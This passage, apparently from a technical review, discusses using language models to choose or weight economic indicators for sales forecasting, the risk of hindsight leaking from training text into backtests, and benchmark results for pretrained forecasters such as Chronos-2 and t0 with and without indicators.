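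A language model used this way is a filter that could replace the keyword search in the tyre study. It could connect "vehicle miles travelled" with tyre wear even if the title doesn't contain the word "freight". At 20 words per title, the titles of the study's 67,851 series total about 1.4 million words, which is a lot for a manager to read but not for a language model. A firm could also rerun the filter with different prompts to see how much the list changes, whereas the tyre study relied on a single interview.

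Scores can also adjust LASSO's penalty. A method called LLM-Lasso, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each input its own penalty weight $w_p$:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_p w_p|\beta_p|.$$

A simple choice is $w_p = v_p^{-\alpha}$, where $v_p$ is the language model's score and $\alpha$ controls how much the forecaster relies on it. Suppose car registrations score 1 and a count of local government jobs scores 0.25. Both have a correlation of 0.3 with tyre sales and are uncorrelated with each other. Ordinary LASSO with a threshold of 0.2 gives both a coefficient of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold for the jobs series rises to 0.8, so only registrations stay in the model. With $\alpha = 0$, every weight is 1 and the scores have no effect. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) uses weights with the same property.

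A wrong score can exclude a useful input. At $\alpha = 1$, LASSO would drop the jobs series even if its correlation with sales were 0.6. LLM-Lasso uses cross-validation to set how much it relies on the scores, but *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) warns that cross-validation is noisy enough to make the method rely on them too heavily. With 60 months of data, this noise would be considerable. The paper's alternative resembles the model of Giannone and colleagues, except that the language model's weights raise or lower each input's own probability of mattering. In simulations, this alternative predicted much better than its rivals when the weights were accurate and remained robust when they were misleading.

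None of this is evidence about market indicators. A sales forecast also needs the right lag for each indicator, which isn't clear from the indicator's name. A search found no study that had a language model choose from a pool of economic indicators and then measured the forecast error on later months, though one may exist. It also found no study comparing a language model's choices with those of a firm's own experts.

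### Hindsight in the training text

Testing a language model on past periods is risky because its training text may describe those periods. Suppose someone asks a current model to choose indicators for forecasting US inflation in 2021. Its training text probably includes many articles that blame shipping costs and chip shortages for that year's inflation, so the model is likely to pick freight rates and semiconductor prices. Few forecasters would have put those at the top of their list in December 2020.

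A rolling-origin evaluation doesn't catch leakage from a language model's training text, because the leak is in the list of indicators the model selects, not in the coefficients. The training text probably includes Welch and Goyal's papers on the equity premium, which report the indicators that failed after 1975.

Telling a language model to ignore everything after 2020 doesn't remove what it learned from later data. Hiding the indicators' names would stop that information from leaking into the selection, but it would also leave the model with no basis for choosing. Using a firm's unpublished sales as the target helps somewhat because those figures can't have been in the training data, but that data may still show which parts of the economy boomed or collapsed in the test years.

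*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) raises the objection that language models in several studies of economic forecasting may have seen the outcomes in their training text. In one of these studies, the models forecast US consumer price inflation about as accurately as the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff, but for years that the training text plausibly covered. The study also tested forecasts, not the choice of indicators. The paper's own benchmark, LiveMacroEval, avoids the training-data problem by collecting each forecast before the official figure comes out.

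The same rule would work for selection. The forecaster would record the language model's list, a list from the firm's experts and a random list of the same length, then wait for new sales data. The wait could be long. Suppose one list lowers the percentage error by half a point on average compared with another, and the monthly difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average difference would reach two standard errors only after about 400 independent months, which means 33 years for one product or one year for 34 products. Real products share the same economy, so their results are not fully independent and the firm would need more than 34 products to finish in a year.

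Using an older language model can shorten the wait for test data. If the model's training text ended in 2023, the forecaster can immediately test its choices on data from 2024 to 2026, although the model being tested is outdated. The forecaster also has to fix the prompt before the test, because trying 50 prompts and reporting the best would be another search on the test period. The replication package for *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) contains the analysis plans and complete transcripts of the agents' work. Records like these let readers check how many attempts came before a published result.

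Another option is to give the language model a narrower task. *Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks* (2026) uses a language model to sort links between companies into types, such as supplier or competitor, and then drops the competitor links. The model never predicts a return, which limits the leak of later information, but text from after the test period could still influence how it classifies a link.

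### Judging each indicator's effect

The closest test on prices and sales, *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026), uses indicators that people had already chosen. It starts with a forecast that the pretrained model Chronos-2 makes from the target's past alone. The language model GPT-5 mini then rates each indicator's likely effect at each future step, from strongly downward to strongly upward, with zero for no effect, and adjusts the forecast based on these ratings. Once the outcome is known, the system tries four alternative sets of ratings and stores the best set for later use if it would have improved the forecast.

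The datasets are hourly electricity prices from five markets, with two indicators for each market; hourly electricity load, with weather data; and daily sales at Rossmann drugstores, with promotions and holidays. On the last 20% of each dataset, the mean absolute error was 2% to 15% lower than with the unadjusted Chronos-2 forecast, and about 8% lower on average.

This result is hard to interpret because the electricity price benchmark dates from 2021, long before GPT-5 mini, so the model's training text could have covered the test period. Kwon and colleagues also gave Chronos-2 no indicators, although it can use them directly, so the comparison can't show whether the language model's judgement is better than passing the indicators to the forecaster. The 13 baselines also don't include a human forecaster.

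In *Augur* (2025), a language model looks for causal links among the indicators, then makes the forecast itself from a prompt that includes those links.

### How Chronos-2 uses an indicator

Early pretrained forecasters mostly used only the target's own past. Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues (2025), in *ChronosX*, attached extra modules to such models to bring in indicators. Chronos-2 has this ability built in, as Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, explain. It processes a target and its indicators as follows:

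1. It rescales each series by that series' own past mean and standard deviation, and compresses extreme values.
2. It cuts each series into patches of 16 time steps and turns every patch into a vector.
3. A time-attention layer combines information from different patches of the same series.
4. A group-attention layer combines information from the target and its indicators at the same patch position.
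5. After many alternating layers of both kinds, the model outputs 21 quantiles for each future step, which describe a range of outcomes.

The model also uses an indicator's future values when they are known, as with planned promotions. Otherwise it marks them as missing, so it can make an ex ante forecast without forecasting the indicator first.

In the fourth step, each series $j$ in the group has a vector $u_j$, and the target's new vector is based on a weighted average:

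$$z = \sum_j a_j u_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The model computes the score $s_j$ by comparing the target's patch with that of series $j$. Its parameters stay fixed when it is applied to a new dataset, but the scores depend on the data, so the same indicator can get a large weight for one product and a small one for another. Forecasters call this learning from context.

Chronos-2 learned this ability from artificial data. Its developers generated about 12 million sets of 2 to 32 linked series, some linked within the same time step and others with a delay. The firm doesn't estimate a new coefficient for each indicator, so the earlier formula for estimation error doesn't apply. A chance pattern in 60 months of sales can still distort the model's forecasts.

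A very large pool would also be a problem, because the weights add up to one and even a useless indicator gets some weight. If the target's own patch has a score of 3 and every useless indicator has a score of 0, one useless indicator gets 5% of the weight, ten together get 33%, and a hundred get 83%. These shares overstate the harm, because an indicator can have a large weight but a vector that has little effect. Still, Ansari and colleagues trained the model on groups of at most 32 series and saw benefits only up to about 256. The tyre manager's keywords matched 1,082 series, so even that pool would need further pre-screening.

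### Accuracy with and without indicators

The main benchmark for this ability is *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). It has 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of which include indicators that change over time. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is below that of the seasonal naive forecast, using a geometric average over the tasks. The error is the quantile loss, which measures accuracy across the whole range of forecast outcomes.

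The cleanest comparison is by Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, who ran the same pretrained model, t0-alpha, with and without the indicators.

| Indicators | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Change in loss | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future values known | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | −10% | 19 |
| Past values only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | −4% | 9 |

Both gains are statistically significant. The second row matters more to a firm that uses market indicators, because it can't know next year's car registrations.

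The largest gains came from indicators with an obvious effect. Official forecasts of load, solar and wind power cut the loss on German electricity prices by 51%, and information on promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43% for daily Rossmann sales. In JudgeCast, the language model's adjustments lowered the mean absolute error by only 15% and 9% on data from the same two sources. The error measures and base models differ, but the gap suggests that Chronos-2 with indicators, a baseline missing from JudgeCast, would have been hard to beat.

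Forecasts got worse on 11 of the 30 tasks with known future values, in one case by 15%. The model can therefore give weight to indicators it should ignore.

According to Meyer and colleagues, the leading pretrained models on the 42 tasks with indicators are TimesFM-3.0 (with a skill score of 48.2), Chronos-2 (47.0), t0-beta (46.2) and TiRex-2 (44.8). All four can use indicators. Toto-2.0-1B, which can't, scores higher than t0-alpha over all 100 tasks (44.4 against 42.2) but lower on these 42 (38.9 against 39.7). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general model of tabular data, with no special training on time series, placed sixth on the full benchmark.

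Switching on group attention in Chronos-2 raised its skill score across all tasks by 4.1 points. Part of this gain comes from forecasting related targets together rather than from using indicators. *Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier report on the model, separates the two effects and finds the largest gains on tasks with indicators.

These tasks test how well a model weights a short list of indicators that people had already chosen. No task has more than 14 indicators that change over time. Most of the indicators are weather, calendar or promotion data, and only three tasks pair economic targets with past-only economic indicators. The benchmark also emphasizes links within the same period more than leads. When Ansari and colleagues left delayed links out of the artificial training data, the skill score for point forecasts fell from 35.2 to 33.9. Leaving out same-period links lowered it to 32.8.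 A firm looking for leading indicators depends more on the training data with delayed links.

### Irrelevant indicators

Meyer and colleagues included decoys with no signal in their artificial training data so that the model could learn to ignore them. They also tested the model on the German electricity task after shifting the two real indicators in time or shuffling their hours at random. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the loss, which removed about all the benefit of the indicators.

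The shuffled indicators still gave better forecasts than no indicators. Meyer and colleagues explain that these indicators keep information about the general level, but random hours from the whole record contain almost no information about tomorrow's prices. The result may be a quirk of this task. Two meaningless indicators did no harm, which is mildly reassuring, but a firm may have hundreds, and the result doesn't show whether that many would be harmless.

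*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (Das, Goyal and Yadav, 2026) tested the effect of adding whole groups of series. It used Chronos-2 to forecast ten US Treasury interest rates and seven technology stocks one and three months ahead. For 2010 to 2025, the average percentage error for the interest rates was 11.9% when the model forecast each rate alone and 5.2% when it used all ten. Adding the seven stocks raised the error to 5.4% and made the forecasts worse for eight of the ten rates.

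That first improvement looks too good for a forecast made without future data. Over the longer period from 2000, using the other rates lowered the root mean squared error for the ten-year rate from 0.22 to 0.03 percentage points. An investor who could forecast the rate that accurately up to three months ahead could make large profits. The model may have been given the future values of the other rates, in which case it only had to interpolate the ten-year rate between the seven-year and twenty-year rates. The errors are smallest for the middle maturities, which fits this explanation, but Das and colleagues don't describe their inputs in enough detail to settle it.

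### Economic data and short sales records

A pretrained forecaster can also benefit from hindsight if its training data include the test series. If a model was trained on a task's dataset, fev-bench replaces its score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. It does this for t0-alpha on eight tasks, including some based on FRED-MD, the standard US panel. None of the benchmark's datasets were used to train t0-beta.

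Das and colleagues argue that their results are free of leakage because their forecasts were more accurate for the years after 2023 than for earlier years. This is weak evidence, because the two periods weren't equally hard to forecast. Short-term interest rates were close to zero for much of the earlier period, which inflates percentage errors.

Pretrained forecasters' results on economic data have improved. Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which these models did no better than factor models on a large set of US series. In the 2026 study by Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-2 forecast 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. It was about as accurate as exponential smoothing when it forecast each component alone. When it forecast related components together, it was more accurate on most of them, both three and twelve months ahead. The extra information came from other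 consumer prices, so the experiment didn't test outside indicators such as interest rates or car registrations.

The closest match to a firm with 60 months of sales is the monthly version of M5, a retail dataset with 30,490 sales series and a median history of 58 months. Its eight indicators cover product prices, calendar events and the days on which customers receive food stamps. Adding them changed t0-alpha's loss by less than 2%. This is also weak evidence, because the task has only one test year and t0-alpha was trained on M5. For monthly data with short histories, Ansari and colleagues recommend checking Chronos-2 against conventional statistical methods, which may do as well.
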